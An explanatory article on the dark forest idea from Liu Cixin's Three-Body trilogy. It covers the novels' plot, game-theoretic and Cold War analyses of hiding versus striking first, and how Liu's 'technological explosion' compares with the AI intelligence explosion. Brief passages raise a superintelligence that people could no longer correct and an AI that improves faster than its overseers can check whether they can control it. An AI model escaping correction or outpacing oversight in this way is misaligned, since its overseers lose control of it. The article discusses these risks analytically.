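# The Three-Body Problem's dark forest and its place in thinking about AI

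## What are the dark forest and cosmic sociology?

The dark forest is a picture of the universe from the novels of the Chinese science fiction writer Liu Cixin. Every civilization in it hides, and destroys any other it finds, because none can tell what another intends and a wrong guess means extinction. Characters in the novels derive it from "cosmic sociology", an invented science that starts from two axioms, one about survival and one about growth. Outside fiction, the idea is best known as a possible answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have found no trace of other civilizations in a galaxy with room for many.

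Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since borrowed the picture, replacing the alien with a machine or a rival country. In their field, alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what people intend, and checking that they do. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task. If people built one and got its alignment wrong, they might be unable to correct it afterwards.

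### The story

Liu was a computer engineer at a power plant in the mountains of Shanxi province when he wrote the trilogy. Its formal title is *Remembrance of Earth's Past*, but Chinese readers call it *Three Body*. The first volume, *The Three-Body Problem*, began as a serial in 2006 and came out in English in 2014. *The Dark Forest* followed in 2008 and *Death's End* in 2010, and their English editions came out in 2015 and 2016.

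During China's Cultural Revolution, Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist at a secret military base, finds that she can use the Sun to amplify a radio signal. She has lost all faith in humanity, and she reveals Earth's position to the Trisolarans, who live four light-years away on a planet with three suns. The chaotic motion of those suns has repeatedly destroyed Trisolaran civilization, so they want somewhere stable to live. Their invasion fleet will take about four hundred years to arrive.

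The Trisolarans send sophons ahead of their fleet. Each sophon is a single proton turned into a supercomputer. Sophons spy on everything on Earth, report home instantly and spoil the experiments that new physics would need. But they cannot read human thoughts, so for its defence the United Nations gives four people, called Wallfacers, enormous resources to prepare secret strategies. Each strategy exists in full only in its Wallfacer's head.

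Secrecy of this kind is foreign to the Trisolarans. Their brains display their thoughts to anyone nearby, so for them thinking and speaking are the same act. In the prologue of *The Dark Forest* (Liu, 2015), Mike Evans, a human who works for the invaders, tells a Trisolaran about a wolf that dresses as a grandmother to get into a house and eat the children. The Trisolaran cannot follow the story. It reasons that if the wolf communicated with the children, they would have known what it wanted and kept the door shut. Humanity's one advantage is therefore that others cannot read human minds, and the dark forest argument depends on that trait.

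### Two axioms and two unexplained terms

The fourth Wallfacer is Luo Ji, an unambitious sociologist who used to be an astronomer. He has no idea why he was picked, and he is the only one of the four whom the Trisolarans want dead. The explanation is a conversation whose importance he missed at the time.

Liu sets their conversation at the grave of Ye Wenjie's daughter, a former schoolmate of Luo Ji's. Ye suggests that Luo combine his two subjects and study cosmic sociology. He objects that humans know of only one civilization and can't run surveys or experiments on others. Ye agrees and says the result will be purely theoretical, like Euclid's geometry, with everything derived from a few axioms. She adds that distance helps, because a civilization seen from far enough away looks like a point, and the details of its society are no longer visible.

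Liu had tried something similar himself. *But Some of Us Are Looking at the Stars*, Kun Kun's set of profiles of Chinese science fiction writers, describes a program Liu wrote in the early 1990s that treated each intelligent civilization as a single point. He placed as many as 350,000 of them within a radius of 100,000 light-years, and his 286, a slow personal computer of the period, took hours to calculate how they would evolve. Kun finds the program's conclusion somewhat naive but traces Liu's view of the universe back to it.

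Ye's first axiom is "Survival is the primary need of civilization." Her second is "Civilization continuously grows and expands, but the total matter in the universe remains constant." The second axiom eventually makes neighbouring civilizations competitors, because they all draw on the same fixed supply of matter. Ye adds that Luo Ji will need two more concepts, the chain of suspicion and the technological explosion. When he asks what they mean, she says there is no time to explain and leaves him to work them out.

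The chain of suspicion is an endless series of doubts between civilizations, which the political scientist Chenchen Zhang (2024) describes in *The 'Three-Body Problem', the Imperative of Survival*. Civilization A cannot tell whether civilization B is benevolent or malicious. A also cannot tell whether B thinks A is benevolent, which matters because even a peaceful B might attack out of fear. Nor does A know what B believes A thinks of B, and so on. Even if both sides are harmless, each may still have reason to worry about what the other believes.

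The technological explosion is a sudden leap by which a weaker civilization can overtake a stronger one. *Dark Forest Theory*, an online reconstruction of the argument in game theory, says that a civilization's capability may grow exponentially in far less time than it takes to send a message to another civilization and receive a reply. Between stars fifty light-years apart, that exchange takes a century. Humans needed little more than a century to get from the first powered aeroplane to a probe in interstellar space, so a judgment that they were harmless, made by an observer at that distance, could be badly out of date. The technological explosion can be compared to the "intelligence explosion" in debates about AI, a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI systems designing better AI systems.

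### From the axioms to the hunters

Luo Ji eventually puts the pieces together and explains them to his bodyguard, the former policeman Shi Qiang. The reasoning goes roughly as follows.

Suppose A detects B. A could send a greeting, but that would tell B where A is. B's reply would reveal little about its intentions, because a hostile civilization would send friendly words too. A could instead stay quiet and leave B alone. If B is stronger and comes across A later, A's survival depends on B's mercy. If B is weaker, A is safe only for now, since B may make a technological leap before A hears of it. A therefore can't safely spare B just because it is primitive.

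A's only remaining option is to destroy B at once, before B learns that A exists. A may be killing a friend, but under the first axiom survival matters more than anything friendship could bring, so A should accept that loss to avoid being destroyed itself. Any third civilization that detects A will reason the same way about A, which gives A a motive to keep its own position secret. The two rules of the dark forest are therefore to hide and to destroy what you find.

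According to the study guide publisher SuperSummary, Luo Ji's point is that the chain of suspicion drives benevolent and malicious civilizations alike to eliminate others. Zhang compares this with neorealism, the school of international relations that explains what states do by the lack of any authority above them and gives little weight to how they govern themselves. Luo Ji says of the civilizations, "They're all identical," and Zhang remarks that the line could have come from an academic book on the subject. Zhang also calls the dark forest an extreme version of the security dilemma, in which steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe. States in that dilemma usually arm themselves and watch each other, but Liu's civilizations have so much to lose and know so little that they dare not make contact at all.

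Luo Ji pictures the result as a dark forest. Each civilization is an armed hunter moving under cover among the trees, ready to shoot at any sign of another. In Kun's paraphrase, humanity is a foolish child who lights a big fire in the middle of the forest and shouts "I'm here!"

*Dark Forest Theory* uses counterexamples to show that Ye's two axioms do not imply the theory by themselves, although she presents it as a deduction like those in geometry. The theory also depends heavily on Luo Ji's assumptions about distance, secrecy and weapons. According to LitCharts' study guide to *The Dark Forest*, his summary to Shi Qiang includes the claims that communication is virtually impossible and resources are scarce.

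### A test, a threat and a failed peace

Luo Ji tests the idea before he relies on it. As a Wallfacer, he arranges to broadcast the position of a star some fifty light-years away to the universe, then goes into hibernation to wait. He wakes about two centuries later in a comfortable society that expects to beat the invaders. A single Trisolaran probe then destroys almost all of Earth's fleet, more than a thousand ships, in under an hour. During the panic, people learn that something has destroyed Luo Ji's star.

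The star's destruction is weaker evidence for the dark forest theory than the characters first assume. It shows that at least one listener heard the broadcast and was willing to strike, but not that every civilization is a hunter. Liu seems aware of this gap. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the third novel, *Death's End*, many people in the story later argue that the destruction was a coincidence and that the Trisolarans' fear of the theory does not prove it true.

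Liu also shows the chain of suspicion among humans. Five warships, each with about 2,000 people aboard, escape the defeat and head into deep space together. Their commanders realize that each ship's chances improve if it attacks the others, and that the other commanders must have realized it too. Zhang Beihai, the officer who planned the escape, is seconds from firing when his ship is hit. Scarcity and the advantage of shooting first matter more here than distance, which cannot explain mistrust between crews who share a species and a history and can talk without delay.

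With the theory apparently confirmed, Luo Ji uses it to threaten the Trisolarans. If they attack, he will broadcast the position of their world. The two systems are so close together that the broadcast would also expose the Earth, and some third party would presumably destroy both. This threat is dark forest deterrence, a form of mutual assured destruction that relies on a third party to carry out the attack. The Trisolarans turn their fleet aside and begin to share their science. The publisher's introduction to Liu's *Death's End* (2016) describes the Earth half a century after the battle as prosperous and complacent, with real hope that the two peoples could soon live as equals.

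The bargain is possible because Earth and Trisolaris are not in a dark forest with respect to each other. Each knows where the other is, and sophons let them talk without delay. They can therefore negotiate under the threat of attack by unknown hunters.

Deterrence also requires someone who would carry out the threat. Luo Ji is the first Swordholder, the only person with authority to order the broadcast. Over the years people grow uneasy about one man holding so much power, and they choose Cheng Xin, an aerospace engineer from the early twenty-first century, to succeed him. The Trisolarans have studied both. Zhang reports that they put Luo Ji's "degree of deterrence" at about 90 per cent and Cheng Xin's at 10 per cent. Thomas Wade, a ruthless intelligence chief who does not get the post, rates 100 per cent. The Trisolarans attack as soon as Cheng Xin takes over. She does not send the broadcast,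 and they occupy the Earth. Although much of the theory rests on intentions being unreadable, the peace fails because the Trisolarans correctly judged what Cheng Xin would do.

Two human ships in deep space then send the broadcast that Cheng Xin would not send. Three years and ten months later, an unknown attacker fires a small projectile into one of the three suns and wipes out Trisolaris. The shot must have come from a nearby ship, since no projectile could have arrived so soon from another star. In the novel, the attack ends the doubts about the theory. It also puts Earth in greater danger, because Earth's position is now exposed too and the next shot could come from anywhere.

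### Proving that one is harmless

Sophon, the Trisolarans' envoy on Earth, suggests to Luo Ji and Cheng Xin that Trisolaris was destroyed so quickly because it looked advanced enough to be dangerous. This gives Luo Ji hope that other civilizations might spare Earth if it could show that it was no danger to anyone. The English edition calls such a safety declaration a "cosmic safety notice."

People propose returning to farming, hiding their technology, or announcing to the universe that they mean no harm. By the dark forest argument, the announcement would be weak evidence of peaceful intent, because a dangerous civilization could send the same one. Hidden technology would look like a disguise to anyone who found it, and the chain of suspicion would start over.

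The proposal that could work is to slow down light. Humans learn of it from Yun Tianming, a man living among the Trisolarans, who hides the clue in fairy tales to get it past their censors. If light within the Solar System moved too slowly to escape the Sun's gravity, nothing else inside could escape either, because nothing outruns light. The novel calls the result a black domain. Outsiders could see that its inhabitants could not leave, and according to SuperSummary, a projectile crossing into the slow zone would be destroyed.

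A black domain addresses both of the concepts that Ye Wenjie left unexplained. Other civilizations no longer need to know what the people inside want, because those people cannot reach anyone. They also don't need to fear a technological explosion, because slow light would hold back the technology inside. But the people inside could never leave, and one faction on Earth opposes the plan for that reason. Humanity puts its effort into cities sheltered behind the outer planets, where they would survive an attack on the Sun. The attack that comes instead collapses the whole Solar System into two dimensions, so the planets give no protection.

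### Older versions of the idea

Others explained the silence of the sky by fear before Liu did. He was answering the Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi. The modern form of the paradox depends on calculations about travel between stars. *The Great Silence* (Brin, 1983), a survey of the controversy by the astrophysicist and novelist David Brin, starts from the claim that ships slower than light could settle other stars. If so, spacefaring species or their machines should by now pervade the galaxy, yet we see no sign of them. *Xenology*, a popular version of the survey, cites a calculation by Eric Jones of Los Alamos that one slowly expanding civilization could fill the galaxy within sixty million years, little more than one per cent of the Earth's age. The proposed explanations Brin collected range from humans being alone to aliens keeping the Earth as a kind of wildlife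 preserve.

One answer on Brin's list is "deadly probes". The idea goes back to Fred Saberhagen's berserker stories, published from the 1960s onward, about self-reproducing machines that destroy life wherever they find it. In a variant by the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, a paranoid species that wants no competitors fills the galaxy with self-copying probes that wait for new radio traffic and bomb the source. Brin observed that broadcasts of *I Love Lucy* were already spreading through nearby space and could not be called back. Greg Bear's novel *The Forge of God* (1987) came closer still to Liu's imagery, comparing humanity to an infant whose crying in the woods draws the wolves.

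In a 1996 mailing-list post titled *low profile*, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that a favourite idea of the best hard science fiction writers was a galaxy full of life that plays dead to avoid retribution. He thought the idea deserved a game-theoretic simulation and asked for co-authors.

In the older berserker stories, one species that built the machines or lost control of them is enough to endanger a whole galaxy, which may have few living civilizations left. Liu's galaxy can be crowded, and every civilization in it is a danger to the others, including those that would much prefer to be left in peace.

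## Does the argument for striking first hold up?

The dark forest's rule about hiding is much easier to defend than its rule about striking first. Whether a civilization should strike first depends on how often strikes succeed, what resources they take and who else might respond.

The most detailed test of the theory is *Dark Forest Theory*, which Changkun Ou published in April 2026 and revised that September. Ou checked its theorems in Lean, a computer program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof, so the conclusions follow from the assumptions. But humans know of only one civilization, so they can't check whether the assumptions fit the real universe.

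### Five extra conditions

Ye Wenjie's two axioms alone allow peace, for instance between civilizations that can verify each other's goodwill. Ou has to add five conditions to derive hiding and striking. Two of these, unreadable intentions and sudden leaps in power, correspond to the two concepts that Ye left unexplained.

| Condition | What it means | What happens without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
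| No enforcer | Nobody can punish an attacker or make an agreement stick | Waiting beats striking, if the enforcer destroys attackers often enough |
| Unreadable intentions | Friendly and hostile civilizations can send the same messages | Civilizations that have verified each other's goodwill need neither strike nor hide |
| Slow communication | One exchange of messages takes years or centuries | Patient neighbours can keep the peace by threatening to retaliate |
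| Possible sudden leaps in power | A weak civilization may become deadly before anyone can check on it again | Only civilizations that are already hostile pose a threat |
| An advantage to striking first | A first strike can improve the attacker's own chance of survival | A strike that never works is a pure waste |

An enforcer would not have to be infallible. If strikes succeed 70 per cent of the time, an enforcer would only have to add a 49 per cent risk of destruction for attackers to make waiting the better choice, whatever the other side does.

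Slow communication matters because neighbours who deal with each other often can both benefit from keeping the peace. Each holds back because an attack would start permanent hostilities. This works only if the future counts for enough, which depends on the communication delay multiplied by the rate at which a civilization discounts the future. Suppose that a round of peace is worth 3 to each side, attacking a peaceful neighbour is worth 5, and mutual hostility is worth 1. By Ou's formula, a civilization that discounts the future at 1 per cent a year could then keep the peace with neighbours up to about 35 light-years away. A more patient one, with a rate of 0.1 per cent, could do so up to about 350 light-years away. The argument applies only if the victim survives to retaliate, so it is more useful for conflicts that stop short of extinction. Countries can exchange messages in seconds, as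 can people and AI systems, so the condition of slow communication, at least, does not carry over to them unchanged.

The condition about intentions would fail if a peaceful civilization could send a signal that a hostile one would choose not to send. A peaceful sender must lose no more by sending the signal than it gains from being trusted, while a hostile sender must lose at least as much as it would gain. Liu's black domain is such a signal, because a civilization bent on conquest would have to give up conquest to send it.

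Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, give another reason to doubt interstellar messages. People learn an unknown language by interacting with its speakers in a shared setting and seeing how they use their words. Civilizations that only exchange signals across light-years cannot do this, so the recipient might not understand even an honest declaration of peace.

Ou's treatment of sudden leaps makes the debatable assumption that a civilization that becomes able to destroy another will try to. Ou acknowledges that this is an interpretation of the condition and does not follow from it. None of the proofs depends on Ye's second axiom, though competition for matter plausibly makes civilizations more dangerous to one another.

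### When striking is safer than waiting

Suppose two civilizations have located each other, and each must strike or wait. Let q be the chance that a strike succeeds and r the chance that the other side strikes. A civilization that waits dies if the other side strikes and succeeds, so its risk is r × q. A civilization that strikes is safe if it succeeds. If it fails, which happens with probability 1 − q, the target learns where the shot came from and shoots back, again with a chance q of success. The striker's risk is therefore (1 − q) × q.

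Striking is safer when r × q is larger than (1 − q) × q, or in other words when r is larger than 1 − q. The full threshold in *Dark Forest Theory* is

r* = 1 − q + K/(qM),

where K is the cost of a strike and M is the loss from extinction. Because M is enormous, the last term almost vanishes and r* ≈ 1 − q.

Luo Ji's reasoning depends heavily on how bad extinction is. But a failed strike can lead to extinction too, so M counts against both choices, and the threshold can't fall below 1 − q however large M is. A civilization whose strikes fail half the time should wait unless it thinks the other side is more likely than not to attack.

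The formula favors attackers in one respect, because it assigns the striker the same risk whatever the other side was about to do, as if the striker always fired first. If the enemy has already fired, destroying it won't stop the shot.

To see what the threshold implies, suppose the base threat is 10 per cent. The base threat is the chance that the other side will strike no matter what, either because it is hostile now or because it turns dangerous before anyone can check on it again. If 5 per cent of civilizations are hostile and 5 per cent of the rest turn dangerous in that time, the base threat is just under 10 per cent. The table gives the risks when strikes succeed 70 or 95 per cent of the time, leaving out the small loss from carrying out a strike.

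| | q = 0.7 | q = 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold for striking | 30% | 5% |
| Risk of dying if one waits and other peaceful civilizations wait too | 7% | 9.5% |
| Risk of dying if one waits and everyone else strikes | 70% | 95% |
| Risk of dying if one strikes | 21% | 4.75% |

With q = 0.7, a peaceful civilization should strike only if it puts the chance of an attack above 30 per cent. The base threat is 10 per cent, so it has no reason to strike. Other peaceful civilizations can make the same calculation, so the chain of suspicion, in which each side worries about what the other believes, does not have to raise the threat above 10 per cent.

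In the novel, by contrast, each further doubt seems to add to the fear. On that view, the 10 per cent rises to 19 per cent once a civilization allows for others striking out of fear, to 27 per cent once it allows for their fear of its fear, then to 34 per cent, and so on towards certainty. Ou's article made the same argument until the September revision. The arithmetic is right, but the axioms and the five conditions don't imply its assumption that peaceful civilizations differ so widely in their readiness to shoot that some would do so at almost no provocation.

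Mutual restraint is therefore an equilibrium when q = 0.7, meaning that neither side would do better by changing its own choice. Mutual striking is also an equilibrium, because a civilization that is sure of being attacked faces a 70 per cent risk if it waits and a 21 per cent risk if it strikes. Two peaceful civilizations that expect each other to attack will both strike, though both would be safer if both waited.

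To choose between the two equilibria, Ou asks which action is risk-dominant, meaning the better reply when the other side is equally likely to do either thing. If a peaceful civilization strikes half the time, the base threat raises the chance of an attack to 55 per cent. Waiting then carries a risk of 38.5 per cent and striking a risk of 21 per cent, so striking is risk-dominant. With this base threat, that holds whenever strikes succeed more than 45 per cent of the time. Ou also proves that if each side has a slightly inexact estimate of how well strikes work, both end up making the risk-dominant choice. The case for striking therefore survives, but on narrower grounds than Luo Ji's. Both sides would be better off with restraint, but neither can count on the other not to strike.

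With q = 0.95, the threshold falls to 5 per cent, which is below the base threat. A peaceful civilization then does better to strike even if every other peaceful civilization refrains. They can all work this out, so the chance of an attack jumps from 10 per cent to certainty in one step, and mutual striking is the only equilibrium left. Luo Ji's universe is like this, since the strikes on his star, on Trisolaris and on the Solar System all succeed.

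### The Cold War version

American strategists worked on the same problem in the 1950s. The economist Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether a small chance of attack could grow through a "multiplier" effect, as each side took account of what the other feared. He wanted to know whether two rational players who understood their predicament could still fall victim to it.

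Two years later his RAND colleague Daniel Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, described what he called the "critical risk", the chance of an American attack at which Soviet leaders would find striking and waiting equally attractive. It equals the loss from striking first divided by the loss from being struck first, both measured against having no war. With the figures above for q = 0.7, that is 21 divided by 70, or 30 per cent. Ou's r* is the same quantity.

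Ellsberg used the idea to judge weapons. Missiles on submarines, or in hardened or mobile launchers, are difficult to destroy in a surprise attack, so they raise the enemy's critical risk and give it less reason to shoot on a false alarm. He was wary of putting vulnerable missiles at fixed sites in Europe because they would be useful in an American first strike but would not survive a Soviet one, giving both sides more reason to strike early. In Ou's terms, a country that protects its means of retaliation lowers q. Research on the security dilemma similarly ties the dilemma's severity to whether attack or defence has the advantage.

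Rivals on Earth can also make their intentions easier to read. The LessWrong post *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"* reproduces a passage from Schelling's later book in which he discusses a suggestion by the physicist Leo Szilard. Szilard suggested that a country might want to give foreign spies immunity, because they may be the only people who can convince its enemy that it is not preparing a surprise attack. Liu's hunters have no spies in one another's camps, except for the Trisolarans, who have sophons on Earth.

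Ou traces the problem back further, to Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* of 1651. Hobbes described a "state of nature" in which people have no ruler, want above all to stay alive, and have reason to attack one another out of fear. They can escape by submitting to a sovereign who keeps order. Civilizations that cannot verify promises and must wait centuries for an answer have no obvious way to establish a sovereign.

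Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis argue that contact without real communication leads to a "Hobbesian trap", in which fear pushes both sides towards the risk-dominant choice and possibly mutual destruction. They conclude that contact is an underestimated existential risk and that spreading even the location of another civilization would be dangerous. Ou's threshold shows that fear makes striking the safer choice only if strikes succeed often enough, a condition their informal argument leaves open.

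### Why hiding is easier to defend

A civilization that nobody has found yet faces a different decision. By Ou's formula it should hide if

(extra chance that others find it) × (extra chance of dying once they do) × M

is larger than the benefits of contact and the cost of hiding put together. Suppose that broadcasting raises the chance of discovery by only one in a thousand. With a base threat of 10 per cent and q = 0.7, discovery adds up to 7 per cent to the risk of death even if every peaceful civilization holds its fire. Hiding is then the better choice if extinction is at least about 14,000 times as bad as losing the benefits of contact and paying to hide. For a civilization that puts survival above everything else, it is.

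The size of M does settle the choice between broadcasting and staying silent, because in the model only broadcasting adds a risk of extinction. The case for hiding requires only that some civilizations are hostile and that broadcasting makes discovery more likely. It does not depend on a chain of suspicion or on strikes usually succeeding. The case gets stronger with more neighbours.

The result depends on treating the benefits of contact as ordinary gains. If a neighbour's help could save a civilization from some other disaster, staying silent would also carry a risk of extinction, and silence would no longer automatically be the better choice.

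Hiding might also spread without anyone choosing it. In *Too Damned Quiet?*, an essay written in 2005, the physicist Adrian Kent (2011) suggested that something like natural selection could operate between the stars. If conspicuous species tend to die out, most survivors will be inconspicuous. Some will have hidden out of prudence. Others will have lacked the intelligence or interest to announce themselves, or will have taken a form that nobody else recognises as life.

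In *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) finds it quite reasonable to fear a galactic killer, but objects to the claim that every civilization should become one. Ou draws a similar distinction between silence and preemption. Smith also writes that universal extermination does not look like a robust equilibrium. On Ou's figures, that equilibrium is fragile when strikes often fail and hard to escape when they nearly always work.

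Smith's other main objection threatens the case for hiding too. Space is mostly transparent, so a civilization could search for others with large telescopes or probes, even if nobody broadcasts. He estimates that seeing one-centimetre details from ten light-years away would take an instrument the size of Saturn's orbit, which he rules out. Large structures and machines that emit a lot of energy would be much easier to spot. If civilizations can be found by telescope anyway, keeping quiet offers very little protection, and the first term in Ou's formula shrinks towards zero. The most powerful civilizations could inspect every star and destroy whatever they found. Smith takes the survival of low-tech humans as a sign that nobody is doing so.

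Civilizations might instead hide by never building anything conspicuous, but Smith asks who would then be left to exterminate the others. A civilization could perhaps keep a weapon hidden, though using it might expose the civilization.

Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence that broadcasting is safe. The LessWrong post *Dark Forest Theories* points out that humans invented radio only a little over a century ago. For an attack to have reached us by now, a hostile civilization would have to be within about fifty light-years and able to detect the faintest early signals. Any civilization farther away has not yet had time to hear our signals and respond.

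### Two simulated galaxies

Ou also built two simulations. In the first, a hundred civilizations at random positions inherit their behaviour rather than reason about it. Each one either broadcasts or hides, and either strikes whatever it finds or leaves it alone. Ten per cent are hostile and always strike. Light and weapons take time to travel, a failed strike provokes retaliation, and any strike may expose the attacker to everyone else. When a civilization dies, a survivor's descendant takes its place, and survivors with more peaceful contacts tend to leave more descendants.

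Ou ran this twelve times for 3,000 steps, with strikes succeeding 70 per cent of the time. The share of civilizations that broadcast fell from 70 per cent to 5 per cent or less in every run, as the theory predicts. But the habit of striking also fell to 2 per cent or less, even though striking is risk-dominant at these values according to the earlier calculation.

That calculation assumes that both sides have found each other. In the simulation, most targets had not found the attacker, so killing them removed few immediate threats. Failed strikes provoked retaliation, and visible ones drew attention. Striking survived as a strategy only when Ou made 30 per cent of civilizations hostile, raised the success rate of strikes to 95 per cent and made them invisible to third parties. In eleven of twelve runs under those conditions, strikers made up between 15 and 85 per cent of the non-hostile civilizations,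 and they were a majority in four. When no civilizations were hostile and there was enough to gain from contact, most kept broadcasting.

The second simulation is closer to the novel. Civilizations start small, grow, and use Ou's formulas to decide what to do. Occasionally one jumps to five times its previous capability. Larger civilizations are easier to find, but their strikes on smaller ones are more likely to succeed. Every civilization begins by believing that almost nobody strikes and revises that belief as it watches what happens to others.

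Silence spread here too, and only about 10 per cent of established civilizations still broadcast. Strikes continued, but almost all were against weaker civilizations. Non-hostile civilizations struck 68 per cent of those they found that were at least five times smaller than themselves, 60 per cent of those two to five times smaller, 1 per cent of their near-equals, and none that were larger. An equal might survive and strike back, while a much weaker target would almost certainly die, and any retaliation would be feeble.

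Non-hostile civilizations typically struck 36 per cent of everything they found, and 37 per cent when Ou removed all the hostile ones, so hostile neighbours were not the reason for the strikes. The rate depended far more on how much a civilization lost by striking. In the main runs, this was 0.05 per cent of the loss from extinction. When Ou raised it to 5 per cent, the share of discoveries that ended in a strike fell to 1 per cent. Without sudden leaps in power, the share was 18 per cent instead of 36.

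Newcomers arrived broadcasting because they believed it was safe, and only 13 per cent of them lasted 100 steps. About 20 civilizations were alive at any one time. When Ou fixed all capabilities at the same level, almost every civilization still hid, but no non-hostile one struck first. In that case, 87 per cent of newcomers survived and the population rose to about 160.

These numbers depend on settings that Ou chose, and neither simulation allows for alliances or movement. Still, the results suggest that the killing in the novel has more to do with unequal strength than with suspicion, since equally strong civilizations can distrust one another without attacking.

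### Who else is watching?

An attacker also risks being noticed because, as Kent observed, it is difficult to prey on a conspicuous planet without becoming conspicuous. Even if the attack itself went undetected, observers elsewhere would notice that a familiar signal had stopped and might come to investigate. The attacker could make it look as though its victims had destroyed themselves, but this would stop being believable if it happened repeatedly in one region.

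If fear of witnesses deterred every attack, though, broadcasting would be safe and nobody would need to hide. Kent addresses this by imagining a mixture of species with different degrees of caution. Some of them might attack a neighbour that broadcasts, whatever its intentions, because its signals draw predators to the area.

Harvey Dam, of the University of Utah's school of computing, has calculated how much unseen third parties can change the decision whether to strike first. In his model, no civilization can be sure that it has found everyone nearby. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) starts with a case that strongly favours striking, in which a civilization has found a neighbour that it knows will attack at every opportunity. The civilization wants to be alive at the start of as many of three time steps as possible. It has a 90 per cent chance of surviving a quiet step. The neighbour's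 attacks kill 99 per cent of the time, and the civilization's own strike destroys the neighbour 90 per cent of the time.

The civilization is certain to be there for the first step and has a 0.9 chance of reaching the second, whatever it does. Its chance of reaching the third is about 0.73 if it strikes and less than 0.01 if it does nothing. It can therefore expect to be there for 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it doesn't, a difference of 0.72.

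Now suppose a third party is watching. In the worst case for the striker, this third party was going to destroy the aggressor anyway. It then protects the civilization if the civilization holds its fire, and attacks if the civilization strikes. Holding fire gives close to 2.8 steps and striking close to 1.9, so restraint is ahead by 0.9. This balances striking's advantage of 0.72 without a third party when the chance of such a case is 0.72 ÷ (0.72 + 0.9), or about 44.5 per cent. If the civilization puts the chance that an unseen party will act at or below that figure, striking is the better choice whatever else it believes. Above it, the better choice depends on what the civilization thinks the third party would do.

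Dam proves that this threshold is always below one half, however much the civilization knows about the neighbour it has found. The only exception is a civilization that knows every other option would destroy it. An argument for striking first that considers only the two parties therefore fails once there is an even chance that somebody else will act, because some plausible assumption about that third party reverses the conclusion. Arguments for cooperating or doing nothing fail in the same way, and Dam recommends none of the three. In one of his examples, a civilization gains by striking a harmless neighbour. The strike reveals the civilization to a weak attacker, and a much stronger attacker goes elsewhere because it expects that the civilization may already be gone.

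This test is demanding because the choice must be right under every possible belief about third parties. A civilization with some evidence about how third parties behave could still have good reason to strike. The threshold also depends on what unseen parties can do. Over two hundred later steps, it falls from 0.445 to 0.039, but if third parties never help, it is 0.474 over the same period. If the nearest third party is too far away to respond soon, the threshold can rise well above one half.

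Dam examined sixteen earlier treatments of the decision to strike first, nine about civilizations and seven from research on human conflict. Ten assume that everyone involved is known. The other six include unseen parties only in simulations, in informal arguments, or in games where strikes and replies arrive instantly. Ou's threshold also leaves out unseen parties, though his simulations include witnesses. The sixteen are not a systematic sample, but they include every treatment of a strike between civilizations that Dam found.

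Dam's survey includes an informal argument by Janne Korhonen, who wrote in 2013 that an attacker would need to be sure that it has identified its target, that its weapon will hit, that the hit will destroy the target, and that no undetected civilization will retaliate. An attacker that is 95 per cent sure of each still faces about a 19 per cent chance that something goes wrong.

A crowd of unseen civilizations can also make being discovered more dangerous. *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy* (Navarro and Pereau, 2026) includes a game about an anonymous attack on a planet that many others have discovered. Each of them wants the planet destroyed but would prefer that another carry out the strike. As their number grows, the chance that at least one strikes approaches 1 − c/v, where c is the cost of a strike and v is the benefit. If the cost is a tenth of the benefit, that chance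 approaches 90 per cent. Because the attack is anonymous, the attacker has no witnesses to fear. The game strengthens the case for hiding but doesn't show that any particular civilization ought to strike.

In *Saved by the Dark Forest*, Jebari and Asker (2024) draw a more hopeful conclusion from a crowded galaxy. If humans found one civilization nearby, there would probably be many more that they had not seen. Humanity's survival among so many neighbours would suggest that something keeps them from attacking. If both sides reasoned this way, neither would expect a strike and they would avoid the trap. Jebari and Asker leave open what prevents the attacks. Contact is safe if civilizations generally leave one another alone, but it could end Earth's protection if Earth has survived only because nobody has noticed it yet.

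## Is Liu's "technological explosion" the same as an AI intelligence explosion?

Liu's technological explosion and the intelligence explosion are different ideas, although an intelligence explosion could cause a technological one. Liu's term covers any leap in technology, whatever its cause, while an intelligence explosion comes from AI systems designing better AI systems. Liu uses the possibility of a leap to explain why distant civilizations are dangerous, whereas writers on AI worry about a leap by systems that people build.

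### Luo Ji's leap and Good's loop

In *The Dark Forest*, Luo Ji compares the billions of years that life has existed on Earth with the roughly three hundred years in which humans developed modern technology. He argues that this is an explosion on the timescale of the universe, and that any civilization might go through one. A weak neighbour may therefore be strong by the time a fleet reaches it.

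The Trisolarans face this problem during their four-century voyage to Earth. In the first novel they work out that humans took about a hundred thousand years to get from hunting to farming, a few thousand to reach industry, two hundred to reach the atomic age, and only decades to reach the information age. At that rate the fleet would meet an enemy stronger than itself. The Trisolarans use the sophons to hold back human physics, which prevents the leap while leaving humanity alive.

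The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion and that human intelligence would be left far behind.

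Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, that successor designs one 5 per cent better, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine improves on its designer, but capability levels off about 21 per cent above the first machine's. Runaway growth requires gains that don't shrink like this, and Good's definition does not guarantee them.

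Luo Ji's argument only requires that technological leaps be possible, whatever causes them. Humans made the leap he describes without AI. An astronomer on another planet who watched Earth go through an intelligence explosion would see a technological explosion, but could see the same thing if humans had discovered new physics.

The two arguments also measure speed against different delays. In the novels, a leap is sudden if it takes less time than news of it takes to arrive. Between stars two hundred light-years apart, a century of steady progress could count as sudden. People can examine an AI system every day, so the delay that matters is the time they need to find out what it can do and whether they can control it. If that takes a year, a system that improves greatly in six months will have changed before they finish.

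Luo Ji concludes that a civilization should destroy a weak neighbour before that neighbour's technology leaps ahead. Good, by contrast, wanted an ultraintelligent machine built soon, and wrote that human survival "depends on the early construction" of one (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). He added that it would be the last invention people need make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control (quoted in a later book on the reading site Bookmate).

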